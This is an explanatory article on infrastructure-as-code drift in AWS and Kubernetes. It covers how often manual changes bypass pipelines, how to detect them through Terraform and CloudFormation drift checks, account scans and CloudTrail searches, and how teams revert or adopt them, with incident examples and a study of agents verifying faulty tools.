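Datadog's customers send it their CloudTrail logs, so it could count real calls instead of asking people about their habits. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps*, published in April 2024, covered a window of 14 days. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2025) repeats the 38 per cent and gives March 2025 as its window. Both editions looked for the same nine types of call:

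- **Servers and applications:** RunInstances, CreateInstances, CreateCluster and RegisterTaskDefinition.
- **Databases:** CreateDBCluster and CreateDBInstance.
- **Networks and logins:** CreateVpc, which creates a private network; CreateKeyPair, which creates a key for logging in to servers; and AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, which adds an inbound firewall rule.

The last of these calls opened port 5432 in the earlier example, so that console edit would have counted. The list contains no calls that delete resources, resize them or change access permissions, so deleting a production database in the console would not have counted.

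Large organisations usually divide their infrastructure among several AWS accounts, such as one for testing and one for production. Datadog did not identify which accounts were for production, so it counted an organisation only if every account the organisation monitored with Datadog had at least one of the nine calls made from the console. It assumed that at least one of those accounts was for production.

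This rule probably excludes many large organisations that change production by hand, because a single archive account with no console changes removes a company from the count. If an organisation has ten accounts, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of containing a console change, the chance that all ten do is only 11 per cent. The assumption can also inflate the count, because Datadog would wrongly include a company that monitors only its test accounts.

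Some of the organisations in the 38 per cent may have had no gated path to bypass. In the 2025 edition, 80 per cent of organisations on AWS used at least one infrastructure-as-code tool. Even if the other 20 per cent all made console changes, at least 18 per cent of organisations used both code and the console. Datadog confirms that some did both but gives no number. The share that bypassed a policy gate could be smaller than the share that used both, since a team can use Terraform without a policy gate.

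Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the share of organisations using infrastructure as code on AWS rose from about 71 per cent to 80 per cent, while the share making console changes stayed at 38 per cent. However, the 2025 console figure covers a month rather than 14 days, so it should have been higher if habits had not changed. Console changes may therefore have become less common.

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), published in February, does not update the 38 per cent figure, so the newest data behind that figure are from March 2025. The report's five findings cover software vulnerabilities, the age of software libraries and the security of GitHub Actions pipelines.

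### How to recognise a manual change in the logs

To pick out the console calls, Datadog used a method by Arkadiy Tetelman, who writes a blog on security. As Tetelman, in *Detecting Manual AWS Console Actions*, explained in 2019, CloudTrail had no field that stated whether a call came from the console. He relied on the user agent, the log field that identifies the software behind a request. His rules select a call if it meets three conditions:

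- The user agent is one that the console uses, such as "console.amazonaws.com", or starts with "Mozilla/", as web browsers' user agents do.
- The name of the call does not start with "Get", "Describe", "List" or "Head", which usually indicate that it only reads.
- AWS did not make the call internally.

Tetelman built the list of user agents by trial and error, for the services his employer used. He wanted it for alerts. The company gave all its engineers full console access and notified the security team whenever someone made a change there.

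Datadog's method misses every manual change made outside the console, because command-line tools and scripts have different user agents. If the engineer had opened port 5432 from the command line, the database would have been just as exposed, but Datadog would not have counted the change. The method also misses Terraform runs from a laptop. Datadog used the user agent to detect infrastructure as code too, so it would have counted such a run as evidence that the organisation used infrastructure as code.

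In *Detecting Manual AWS Actions*, Tetelman (2024) called his earlier approach "misguided" because its list of user agents could never be complete and he wanted to know about all manual changes, not just those made in the console. His newer rules use the caller's identity. At the company where he then worked, employees could reach AWS only through single sign-on, which named each session after the employee's email address. Any write call from such a session is therefore a manual change, whichever tool the employee used.

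CloudTrail's readOnly field shows whether a call is a read or a write, but AWS marks some reads as writes. Tetelman therefore excludes about a hundred types of call. Some of them are writes, such as opening a support case, but nobody would manage them through Terraform.

Under the newer rules, some employees could still make changes without raising an alert if they first switched to another role and chose a session name without their email address. Tetelman added a second alert for anyone who changes their session name this way. He writes that his rules cover all manual actions, which is true as long as employees have no other credentials. Changes made by a script running on a server with its own key, or by an engineer who had copied the pipeline's key, would not trigger an alert.

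CloudTrail now has a more direct marker, but only for console changes. Elastic's *AWS IAM API Calls via Temporary Session Tokens*, a guide for security analysts, points to the field sessionCredentialFromConsole, which shows that a temporary credential came from a console login.

### Why the share of organisations does not reveal b

Suppose an organisation makes n write calls in a period, and each has an independent chance b of being out-of-band. The chance of at least one out-of-band call is:

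P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If an organisation makes 10,000 calls and each has a 0.005 per cent chance of being out-of-band, it makes 0.5 out-of-band calls on average and has a 39 per cent chance of making at least one. If every organisation were like this, the pipeline would handle 99.995 per cent of all changes, but a study would still find out-of-band changes at about 39 per cent of organisations.

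The result depends heavily on how many calls an organisation makes:

| Write calls in the period | Value of b that gives a 38% chance of at least one | Chance of at least one if b is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.048% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.0048% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00048% | over 99.9% |

In the last column, all the organisations are equally disciplined, but a busy one is almost certain to have at least one out-of-band change and a small one probably has none. The share of organisations with an out-of-band change could therefore rise over the years only because organisations make more changes.

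Real out-of-band calls are not independent, since an engineer who opens the console during an outage may make 20 changes within an hour. If out-of-band calls always came in groups of 20, b would have to be 0.1 per cent, 20 times the earlier value, for an organisation with 10,000 calls to have the same 39 per cent chance of at least one out-of-band call.

If 38 per cent of organisations made every change in the console and the rest made none there, the average b would be 38 per cent. It could be even higher, because Datadog's method misses changes made through typed commands, scripts and Terraform run on laptops.

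### What engineers report in surveys

A 2026 survey by Firefly comes closest to measuring how often teams bypass the pipeline. It found that 48 per cent of teams make out-of-band changes to production several times a week, through the console, typed commands or other manual edits. The survey covers routes that Datadog's count misses, but b also depends on how many changes the same teams make through the pipeline. For a team that makes three out-of-band changes a week, b is about 3 per cent if it makes 100 changes through the pipeline and about 0.03 per cent if it makes 10,000.

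Firefly sells drift detection, so it benefits if out-of-band changes seem common. Its report *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) describes the sample only as "hundreds of infrastructure professionals", and the company's two summaries of the survey differ in places. One links drift to "multiple costly production incidents" for 35 per cent of respondents, while the other says a third linked it to "a costly production incident".

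How Firefly recruits respondents may also affect the results. The previous year's survey, Firefly's *2025 State of Infrastructure as Code* (2025), used a six-minute web form and offered entry into a raffle for a games console. People with a strong interest in infrastructure as code are probably more likely to fill in such a form, and they may have more orderly habits than others or notice drift more.

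Respondents may also understate what they do by hand. Corey Quinn, who hosts the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, says in *The Latest State of IaC with Ido Neeman*, an episode sponsored by Firefly, that companies usually have the main things in code, plus a long tail of resources that people created in the console and "then lie about".

Other figures describe resources instead of changes. In Firefly's *The State of IaC 2025*, 89 per cent of respondents had adopted infrastructure as code, but only 6 per cent had complete coverage. Firefly's *Enterprise Drift Management* puts coverage at most large companies at 60 to 80 per cent of resources, without giving a source. Neither figure can be used as b, because resources change at different rates. Almost every change may still go through the pipeline if the uncovered resources are old servers that nobody touches, but most changes may bypass it if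 those resources include a firewall that engineers adjust every day.

*The Infrastructure Automation Report, 2025* (2025) comes from Spacelift, which sells a platform for running infrastructure code. The research firm Panterra surveyed 413 people who choose infrastructure tools or influence the choice, and asked how their organisations deal with drift. The report gives no figure for how often people cause drift. More than half of the companies took a week or longer to deploy infrastructure changes to production, which is a possible motive for avoiding the pipeline.

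Spacelift (2026) followed this with a survey of 406 leaders and practitioners. According to DataCenterNews, about 35 per cent of them said they were seeing more infrastructure drift. That suggests drift is growing at some companies but does not show how much drift they had before.

Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code company, surveyed 510 engineers for its *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026). Only 10 per cent named configuration drift as their biggest technical challenge, while more chose consistency between environments, cost or security. This is consistent with Firefly's 48 per cent, because a team can make manual changes every week without considering them its main problem.

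Pulumi also asked how teams enforce their policies. Respondents could choose several answers, and 54 per cent said they ran automated policy checks in the pipeline. If that is typical, nearly half of teams have no automated policy gate to bypass, although some require a person to approve each change.

The makers of driftctl interviewed more than 50 teams and surveyed 150 across Europe and the United States, as Stephane Jourdan explained in a talk on HashiCorp's website. The teams described what causes drift and how long it takes to fix, but their definitions of "drift" depended on their set-up.

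### Manual changes in large networks

For computer networks, where engineers also change live settings both by hand and with software, researchers have come closer to measuring how often changes skip the gated path. Akella and Mahajan (2014), in *A Call to Arms for Management Plane Analytics*, noted that even basic facts were unknown, including what fraction of changes people made manually.

*Management Plane Analytics* (Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 850 networks at one large online service provider, using data from August 2013 to December 2014. Whenever a device reported a change, the provider's software saved a copy of the device's settings and the login that had made the change. The researchers compared successive copies and classed a change as automated if the login was a special account for software, and as manual otherwise.

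In 41 per cent of the networks, automation made more than half of each month's changes. The automated share ranged from 10 to 70 per cent, so by this measure people made 30 to 90 per cent of changes by hand, even though the provider recommended the same guidelines for all its networks.

That range is probably too high, because the method counts a scripted change as manual if the script runs under an engineer's own login. Operators told Akella and Mahajan that many changes made without a special account may have come from scripts. The data are also more than a decade old.

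A manual change can still go through a gate, for example if colleagues approve the exact commands before an engineer types them, and an automated script with direct credentials may skip one. The manual share would equal b only if the provider had checked all automated changes against its policies and no manual ones.

Facebook's gated path for network changes was a system called Robotron, which generated settings from a central design and, for updates to live devices, showed engineers the differences to review. *Robotron*, a paper about the system, reports that engineers "occasionally bypass" it because of bugs, because they don't know it well, or because they urgently need a change it doesn't support. The paper gives an average of 12.46 changes a week for devices in the main long-distance network, and 2.53 for devices in data centres and smaller sites. It doesn't give the number of bypasses,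 so the share of changes that skipped Robotron can't be calculated from its figures.

A more recent paper, *RoutingBench* (2026), reports the changes made to a global cloud network during one week in early 2025, sorted by type, but it also doesn't record which of them went through the gated path. The rates add up to roughly 300 changes, including about 25 to firewalls and other traffic filters. In a network of that size, a single bypass in a week would make the bypass rate b about 0.3 per cent.

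### A log query that would measure b

An organisation could calculate its own b from its audit logs. Yang and colleagues use such logs to reconstruct changes, but they tested their system on 372 cases of drift that they created themselves, so their results do not show how often engineers cause drift in practice.

On AWS, the calculation could go like this:

1. Collect a month of administrative events from every account. Keep the successful calls that CloudTrail marks as writes, and remove mislabelled reads and routine actions with a list like Tetelman's.
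2. Match the calls to pipeline runs. A call counts as gated only if it used the pipeline's own role during a run that passed the policy gate. This is easiest if the pipeline puts its run number in the session name. A copied pipeline key then stands out, because its calls match no run.
3. Sort the remaining calls by identity into employees, scripts, outside vendors and AWS services such as autoscalers. Emergency sessions should have a group of their own.
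4. Divide the number of calls in each group by the total.

The groups need separate figures because automated services can account for most of the calls. Suppose a company makes 20,000 write calls in a month, of which 7,900 come from gated pipeline runs, 12,000 from autoscalers, 60 from employees and 40 from scripts. Counting the autoscalers as out-of-band gives a b of 60.5 per cent, while leaving them out of the calculation gives 1.25 per cent. Both are correct, but the second better measures how often people and their scripts avoid the gate.

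Counting calls also gives a harmless label the same weight as an open database port, so it would help to calculate b separately for the most sensitive calls. If the same company added 50 inbound firewall rules that month, five of them outside the pipeline, b for firewall rules would be 10 per cent.

Datadog could probably estimate how often changes skip the gated path across many organisations at once. It would have to recognise each customer's pipeline, which is difficult for an outsider, but it already does this for customers whose GitHub Actions pipelines use short-lived credentials, because the log records GitHub as the identity provider. It would still need information from the pipelines to tell which runs had passed a policy gate.

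## How does drift detection find out-of-band changes, and what does it miss?

Teams can look for out-of-band changes by comparing the code with live settings, scanning the whole cloud account for resources that the code doesn't describe, or searching the audit log for changes that did not come from the pipeline. Comparisons and scans find only what still differs when they run, often hours after the change. The audit log also shows changes that someone has since undone, and its entries usually arrive within about five minutes. All three methods detect changes only after they happen, so they cannot prevent them.

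### Comparing the code with live settings

A Terraform plan makes this comparison for the resources in its state file. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* uses the term "refresh" for the step that reads the live settings.

An ordinary plan shows what Terraform would do next, so it can leave out some outside changes. According to *How does the remote state file get used for a standard Terraform*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, users complained loudly that a full list of outside changes was not useful. Terraform now lists an outside change in an ordinary plan only if it seems to have caused one of the planned actions. A refresh-only plan shows all outside changes to managed resources and proposes no changes to the infrastructure. In a demonstration in HashiCorp's *New Terraform Planning Options*, someone deletes a few subnets (sections of a private network) in the AWS console, and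 a refresh-only plan detects that they are gone.

A failed read can look like drift. HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* warns that with misconfigured credentials, Terraform may treat every resource it manages as deleted. The older refresh command then removes them all from the state file without a confirmation prompt. The resources keep running, but Terraform no longer manages them.

HCP Terraform can run the comparison on a schedule, as part of a health assessment. The result shows how many resources have drifted and which changes would make them match the code again. HashiCorp's *Health* gives a 24-hour interval as an example. Health assessments are available only in the Standard and Premium editions, and only for workspaces in remote or agent mode.

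These assessments can stop without anyone intending it. HCP Terraform pauses them when the latest run ends in an error, even if that run was only a preview, and resumes them after a successful run. Starting a new run also cancels any assessment in progress, so a busy workspace may go unassessed. The new runs also check for drift, but someone has to read their plans to notice it.

CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool, groups resources into stacks and describes each stack in a template. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* sets out how a check works:

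1. A person or program requests a check of a stack or a single resource.
2. CloudFormation takes the expected settings from the template and its parameters, then reads the live ones.
3. It marks each resource as in sync, modified, deleted or not checked.
4. For a modified resource, it lists the settings that differ and gives the type of difference.

CloudFormation does not repeat drift checks automatically. AWS suggests scheduling them, for example every six hours for production and daily for everything else. A rule in AWS Config, a service that records resource settings, can also start checks periodically or when a configuration changes, according to AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check*.

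CloudFormation reports a stack as in sync if none of its resources support drift detection, even though it has not compared anything. It can also report drift where there is none, for instance when the template gives a size as 1,024 MB and the live setting is 1 GB.

### Scanning the whole account

An account scan lists the account's resources that the code doesn't manage. It needs permission to read all the account's resources and a record of which ones the code manages. The scan finds resources that someone created in the console and that a comparison would never look up.

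AWS's IaC generator, which writes templates for existing resources, scans for resources that CloudFormation does not manage, according to AWS's *Generate templates from existing resources with IaC generator*. These can include resources that Terraform manages, so a Terraform team would have to exclude those in its own state files.

Each scan covers one account in one region, which is a geographical group of data centres. A company with 20 accounts, each using three regions, needs 60 scans. AWS's *Start a resource scan with CloudFormation IaC generator* gives a scan time of up to 10 minutes for 1,000 resources, and in its sample output a scan of 676 resources takes just under 10 minutes. At 10 minutes per 1,000, a scan of 50,000 resources would take more than eight hours. AWS allows ten scans a day if each covers fewer than 10,000 resources, but only one a day above that. A scan can process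 at most 100,000 resources.

HashiCorp's HCP Terraform has a similar search, which queries cloud providers for resources that Terraform does not manage. From Terraform version 1.17, HCP Terraform can also evaluate policies against the resources a query finds, according to HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk*. A team can therefore apply its policies to a resource that bypassed the gate, but only after the resource exists.

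The driftctl tool compares a Terraform state file with the whole AWS account. The Chief I/O's *AWS Security Group Rules*, where driftctl's makers describe the forgotten office rule, includes a scan of the same set-up. The scan lists the extra firewall rule with its port and address, then exits with an error code that a scheduled job can turn into an alert. The makers recommend running the tool on a schedule, such as hourly.

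Yang and colleagues describe commercial tools, including Firefly's, that keep an inventory by repeatedly scanning everything. The constant API calls across all regions and resource types add work and risk exceeding the provider's request limits, and there is still a delay before the tools detect a change. Yang and colleagues are promoting a log-based alternative, but AWS's daily quotas support their point about request limits.

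AWS Config can record a resource's settings each time they change, which avoids repeated scans. In an example from AWS, recording 1,000 changes this way costs about €3. AWS's *Changing the recording frequency for the customer managed configuration recorder* also describes a daily mode, which keeps only the latest settings from each 24-hour period, and only if they differ from the previous record. In either mode, the team still has to compare the records with its code.

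### Searching the audit log

A log search needs the CloudTrail entries and a way to recognise the pipeline's own calls, such as a run number in the session name. It lists the other write calls, with who made each one and when. For teams that use CloudFormation, AWS suggests automatic rules that flag calls made outside it.

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* puts the average delay between a call and the delivery of its log entry at about five minutes, without a guarantee. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured the delay over a week in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company:

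- The average was about two and a half minutes.
- About 99 per cent of entries arrived within slightly more than five minutes.
- Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes.
- The slowest took more than 16 hours, and Cox found nothing unusual about the slowest entries that would explain it.

These figures are three years old and come from one company. They fit Cox's proposed explanation that CloudTrail collects a region's entries for five minutes and then writes them to a file. In a region with very little activity, nearly every entry took the full five minutes. Cox observes that someone trying to stay undetected for as long as possible might choose a rarely used region.

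The search adds its own delay. Elastic's *Insecure AWS EC2 VPC Security Group Ingress Rule Added* describes a prebuilt search that checks for newly opened firewall ports every five minutes. If log entries take two and a half minutes on average to arrive and the next search runs two and a half minutes later, the alert comes about five minutes after the change. The description gives ports 22 and 3389 as examples, so a team with a PostgreSQL database should check that the search also covers port 5432.

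Elastic's search looks back six minutes each time, so it could miss entries that arrive late. If it selects entries by the time of the call, an entry that arrives seven minutes after the call is already too old for the next search to find. Selecting entries by arrival time, or looking back much further, avoids this problem.

Log searches also take effort to maintain, because the log includes every legitimate change and someone has to keep the list of expected callers up to date. The logging can also be misconfigured. CloudTrail delivers only the events that match a trail's settings, so a trail set to record only reads will contain no changes.

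### What each method misses

| Out-of-band change | Comparison with code | Scan for unmanaged resources | Audit log search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New resource that the code doesn't describe | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Change to a setting that the code leaves out | Often misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Change to a setting that the tool has orders to ignore | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
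| Change to a resource type that the tool doesn't support | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if CloudTrail covers the service |
| Change that someone undoes before the next check | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Change from before the stored log begins | Can find it if it remains | Can find it if it remains | Misses it |
| Edit inside a server, made through remote login | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

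CloudFormation compares only the settings that the template or its parameters specify. If a team relies on a default value and someone changes it, CloudFormation does not report drift, so AWS advises writing out important values even when they are the defaults. HCP Terraform's health assessments report an outside change only if it conflicts with the code, so they may also miss changes to settings that the code doesn't specify.

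Teams create other gaps on purpose with Terraform's `ignore_changes` option, which lists settings that Terraform should leave alone. They often list the number of servers in an automatically scaled group, because Terraform would otherwise keep resetting the number the autoscaler chose. Terraform then also ignores manual changes to that number.

Tools can't compare some settings. AWS never returns certain passwords, and CloudFormation can't compare the live code of a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on request) with the code in the template, so someone could replace the whole program without CloudFormation reporting drift. CloudFormation also skips nested stacks (stacks inside other stacks) unless someone checks them separately. The IaC generator leaves out any resource its user lacks permission to read, and the scan still finishes as if nothing were missing.

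Firewall rules are particularly easy to overlook. AWS's *Best practices for code base structure and organization* recommends declaring them separately from their security group because rules written inside the group's definition can cause problems. This separate style hid the office rule in the driftctl story. CloudFormation's drift results may also be wrong when a group and its rules belong to different stacks.

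Terraform's AWS plugin now offers a remedy. *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources* (jar-b, 2024) proposed a resource type that holds the complete list of items allowed on a parent resource, such as the rules of a security group. A plan detects anything not on the list, and the next apply removes it. Pulumi's *VpcSecurityGroupRulesExclusive* (2026) documents the version for firewall rules. With it, the team in the story could have kept its coding style and still seen the office rule in the next plan, though the rule would have stayed in place until someone ran an apply.

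The audit log has different gaps. An engineer who logs in to a server and edits a file there makes no control-plane API call, so CloudTrail doesn't record the edit. A log search also can't find a firewall rule created before the oldest stored entry. A team that starts searching its logs therefore still needs a comparison and an account scan to find earlier changes.

### Can AI agents detect drift when their tools fail?

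All three methods depend on tools that report correctly. Abuzakuk and colleagues built RIVA, published in March 2026, for cases where a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. In one example, an agent uses a tool to check whether a server is reachable. The tool looks up an outdated network address, gets a reply from a different machine, and reports success.

RIVA uses two language-model agents. The verifier agent picks a property from the infrastructure code to check. The tool-generation agent chooses a command, runs it, and adds the result to a shared history. The verifier may draw a conclusion only when the history contains results for that property from K different tools. If K is 2, for example, RIVA might check a server by pinging it and sending it a message. The design assumes that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

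The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research test environment that runs applications made of many small services and deliberately introduces faults. The agents had to decide whether something was wrong, locate the fault, or explain its cause. To simulate a faulty tool, the researchers had either the log reader or the performance metrics reader return an empty answer.

They compared RIVA with a ReAct agent, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, and attempted each task five times. The table shows the share of tasks each completed correctly.

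| System | All tools working | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With K set to 2, RIVA averaged 50.0 per cent when a tool was faulty, against 27.3 per cent for ReAct. With all tools working, RIVA never took more than 17 steps, while a third of the ReAct runs reached the 45-step limit.

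The evidence that RIVA copes better with faulty tools is less clear. The faults barely affected ReAct's average, which was 28.0 per cent without them, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with all tools working. ReAct also improved with a broken tool on some tasks, and Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that without the long logs the agent concentrated on the more useful metrics. An empty answer is also a mild fault, since a plausible but wrong one would be harder to notice.

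The researchers attribute most of RIVA's advantage to dividing the work between two agents. But when K is set to 1, so that only one check is required, RIVA still has two agents and does no better than ReAct. The requirement for a second check therefore probably matters more. Requiring a third check made RIVA fail every task, because AIOpsLab did not offer three different ways to check the same property and the agents kept trying until they ran out of steps.

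AIOpsLab tests whether agents can diagnose faults in running applications, which is only part of comparing infrastructure code with a cloud account. Its researchers call it too restrictive and want a test closer to real deployments. A newer model might also score much higher. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how reliably an agent would notice that someone had opened port 5432.

### A database port open for 40 minutes

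Suppose an engineer opens port 5432 to the internet at a random time and closes it 40 minutes later. If a quick scan runs once a day, the chance that it runs while the port is open is:

P(scan sees the open port) = 40 minutes / 1,440 minutes ≈ 2.8%

If the engineer forgets to close the port, the next daily scan will find it after 12 hours on average and 24 hours at most. More frequent scans improve both figures:

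| Time between scans | Chance of seeing a 40-minute opening | Average wait if the port stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.8% | 12 hours |
| 6 hours | 11% | 3 hours |
| 2.4 hours (ten scans a day) | 28% | 72 minutes |
| 1 hour | 67% | 30 minutes |

A team would have to scan at least 36 times a day to be sure of seeing every 40-minute opening, more often than AWS allows with its IaC generator.

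These figures assume that the scan can detect the rule. A team that declares its firewall rules separately and relies on Terraform plans alone has no chance of detecting it, however often the plans run. If engineers open the port only during office hours and the scan runs at three in the morning, it will never catch a 40-minute opening. Even if the openings came at random times, it would take 25 of them before a daily scan had a better than even chance of catching one.

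A log search can catch both the temporary opening and the forgotten one, typically after about five minutes. The security team would usually get the alert for the temporary opening while the port was still open. If the log entry arrived hours late, the team could still learn that the database had been exposed, provided the search included late entries. AWS Config would also record the temporary opening in continuous mode, but normally not in daily mode, because the settings at the end of the day would match those from the day before.

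### Damage that happens before detection

Even a five-minute delay may be too long. In the driftctl story, the auditor reported using a password-guessing tool to get into every customer database within minutes. Closing the port after an alert would keep later attackers out but would not recover data already copied.

Deletions can be faster still. Atlassian's script deleted 883 customer sites in about 23 minutes, an average of about 38 a minute. At that rate, if an alert had led engineers to stop the script five minutes after the first deletion, about 190 sites would already have been deleted.

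Comparing infrastructure with its code can't undo a deletion. If someone deletes a production database in the console, the next Terraform plan will show that it is missing and propose creating it again, but the new database will be empty unless the code tells Terraform to restore a backup.

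## What should happen to an out-of-band change once it is found?

A team that finds an out-of-band change can undo it, copy it into the code, or configure its tools to ignore the difference. The team should immediately close a database port that is open to the internet, while an emergency capacity increase usually belongs in the code. Some tools undo changes automatically, which has led to outages because they can't distinguish a mistake from a repair that is keeping a service running.

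### Revert, adopt or permit

- **Reverting** means changing the live resource back to match the code, usually by running an apply. It is right when the change breaks a policy, was a mistake, or is no longer needed.
- **Adopting** means editing the code to match the live resource. It is right when the organisation still needs the change and the change complies with its policies. If the resource is new, the team also has to import it, which links it to the code through the state file.
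- **Permitting** means telling the tool to ignore a particular setting. It is right when something other than the code, such as an autoscaler, is supposed to control that setting.

Suppose the code specifies four application servers, and an engineer raises the number to ten in the console during an outage. The table compares this change with the open port.

| Response | Port 5432 open to the internet | Servers raised from four to ten |
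|---|---|---|
| Revert | Right, and urgent | Right only after demand has fallen |
| Adopt | Wrong, because the policy gate should refuse it | Right, before the next deployment |
| Permit | Wrong, because the tool would ignore later openings too | Right if an autoscaler will control the number from now on |

If someone needs to reach the database from outside, the team can still close the port and then propose a rule that allows a single trusted address.

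HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* describes deciding whether to keep or revert a change after running a refresh-only plan, which shows what would change in the state file. Accepting the plan updates only that file, so a team that stops there hasn't adopted the change. The code still specifies four servers, and the next ordinary plan will propose removing the other six.

GitLab's *Terraform Broken Main* describes how the software company's staff should respond when a daily check finds a difference between the code and the live infrastructure. They first confirm that an out-of-band change caused it, and not something else, such as a merge that nobody applied. If the change was temporary and is safe to remove, they run the pipeline to undo it. For other out-of-band changes, they find the person responsible and ask them to add the change to the code. Where possible, they undo the live change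 first and then reintroduce it through the pipeline; otherwise, they import it into Terraform.

### How a routine deployment can undo a repair

The morning after the outage, a colleague changes a label in the code. The pull request shows only the label change, but the plan also reduces the number of servers from ten to four. The policy gate will probably approve the plan, because running four servers breaks no rule. If the service still needs nine servers, the deployment leaves it with 44 per cent of the required capacity, and the outage returns.

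Reddit went down on 11 August 2016 after software reversed a manual change that engineers had made as a safety measure. BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* summarises the company's account, and The Register (2016) confirms the year. The engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, which held information about the health of Reddit's servers. They had switched off the autoscaler by hand because it relied on that information. During the upgrade, a package manager detected the manual change and switched the autoscaler back on. Working from incomplete data, the autoscaler shut down many healthy servers within 16 seconds. The site was unavailable for 90 minutes and slow for another 90.

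### CloudFormation's drift-aware change sets

CloudFormation's counterpart to a Terraform plan is a change set. The standard kind compares the new template with the last one deployed and takes no account of the live settings. AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* shows how this can hide the loss of an emergency fix:

1. A team deploys a Lambda function with 128 MB of memory.
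2. During an outage, an engineer raises the memory to 512 MB in the console.
3. Another developer, unaware of this, sets the template to 256 MB.

A standard change set compares 128 with 256, so the developer appears to be doubling the memory. The deployment would actually halve it.

AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets in November 2025 to show all three values. In the example, the developer sees that the live function has 512 MB, cancels the deployment and puts 512 in the template. The next change set is marked "Sync with live", and deploying it clears the drift without modifying the function.

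The same feature can remove a forgotten firewall rule. In another of AWS's examples, a developer opens port 22 for debugging and doesn't close it. A standard change set lists no changes because the template is the same, but a drift-aware one lists the rule for removal.

Drift-aware change sets also create a new risk for teams that don't read them. According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, they revert every drifted resource in the stack to its template, even if the developer edited something else. If the template had still specified 128 MB, a drift-aware deployment would have cut the function from 512 MB to 128 MB, while a standard deployment would have left it at 512 MB.

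Some proposed reversions may be wrong. If one stack contains a database's firewall and another contains the rule that lets an application through it, CloudFormation can treat the rule as drift and remove it. CloudFormation also misses emergency changes to more than two dozen resource types that otherwise support drift detection, because it falls back on comparing templates for those types.

AWS makes two allowances for legitimate changes. CloudFormation does not change settings that AWS services manage, such as the size of an autoscaled group, unless the team has edited them in the template. If a drift-aware deployment fails, CloudFormation restores the settings that were live just before it, including any emergency fix, rather than those in the old template.

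### Continuous reverting in GitOps tools

Some tools revert out-of-band changes without waiting for a deployment. They are common on Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across a group of servers called a cluster. In GitOps, a program in the cluster repeatedly compares the live settings with code in a Git repository and applies the code.

Flux, one such tool, corrects drift at a fixed interval. The example in Flux's *Kustomization* uses ten minutes, and the recommended minimum is 60 seconds. Argo CD, another, doesn't undo manual changes by default. If a team turns on "self-heal", Argo CD applies the code again after five seconds by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. An engineer who adds copies of an application by hand could then lose them almost immediately.

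Flux does not remove a new resource that someone created by hand, because it deletes only objects that it applied earlier and that have since disappeared from the code. Argo CD does not delete resources automatically unless the team enables pruning.

For an emergency change under Argo CD, Adedigba (2026), in *Runbook*, gives engineers this procedure:

1. Turn off automatic syncing for the application.
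2. Make the change and check that the service is healthy.
3. Put the same change in the code and merge it.
4. Turn automatic syncing back on and confirm that no difference remains.

If the engineer turns syncing back on before merging, Argo CD restores the old settings. Adedigba lists this as the way to undo the emergency change.

Pausing a pipeline can also let other changes build up. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2024-09-20* (2024) describes how staff paused a deployment pipeline for an extended period while they updated Terraform's state by hand. When they resumed it, a queued pull request that nobody had noticed ran automatically and, within about a minute, destroyed the network settings that connected the ministry's hosting platform to the internet. Staff restored service 11 minutes later by running Terraform locally, outside the pipeline.

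Continuous reverting can also conflict with other automation. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a cluster in which the code specified many more copies of an application than the autoscaler calculated it needed. At every interval, Flux raised the number of copies and the cluster added a server, then the autoscaler lowered the number and the cluster removed the server. This cycle became a serious incident.

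In August 2026, Flux announced a way for teams to permit differences in individual settings. Previously, they had to exempt a whole resource or turn off correction for a whole group of resources. Now Flux can, for example, ignore the number of copies of an application while still correcting its other settings.

The gate has little control over an ignored setting, although it can still check an autoscaler's limits. Flux preserves manual edits to the setting as well as the autoscaler's changes. If the autoscaler owns the setting, Flux also ignores new values in the code, so colleagues could approve a lower number and the pipeline could deploy it without changing the cluster.

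### When adopting a change causes the outage

On 2 December 2025, engineers at AdGuard VPN enlarged the disks of a database cluster that was running out of space. This took about ten minutes and interrupted nothing, according to the company's incident report, *When a “simple” Redis disk resize in Kubernetes turns into a VPN*. Problems began an hour later, when the engineers tried to update Kubernetes' description of the cluster to match the new disks.

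Kubernetes doesn't allow edits to the disk size in that description. The engineers therefore deleted the object that held the description, left the database running, and created the object again with the new size. This caused Kubernetes to restart the whole database cluster. It restarted each copy before the previous one was ready, because the team had not set up the necessary health checks. Some copies failed to rejoin, and a service that depended on the database ran out of memory. The downtime lasted about 50 minutes.

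Adedigba recommends the same workaround in a runbook and expects no restarts or downtime, so the workaround's safety seems to depend on details of the set-up. A team can reduce the risk by rehearsing such a step on a test system. If it uses Terraform, it can also check the plan, which should propose no change to a resource that now matches its code.

### How NSync writes a change into code

NSync, the system that Yang and colleagues built, automates adoption with a language model. It starts from the Terraform code and the CloudTrail log:

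1. **Filter the log.** NSync removes calls that only read, repeated attempts, and details such as timestamps.
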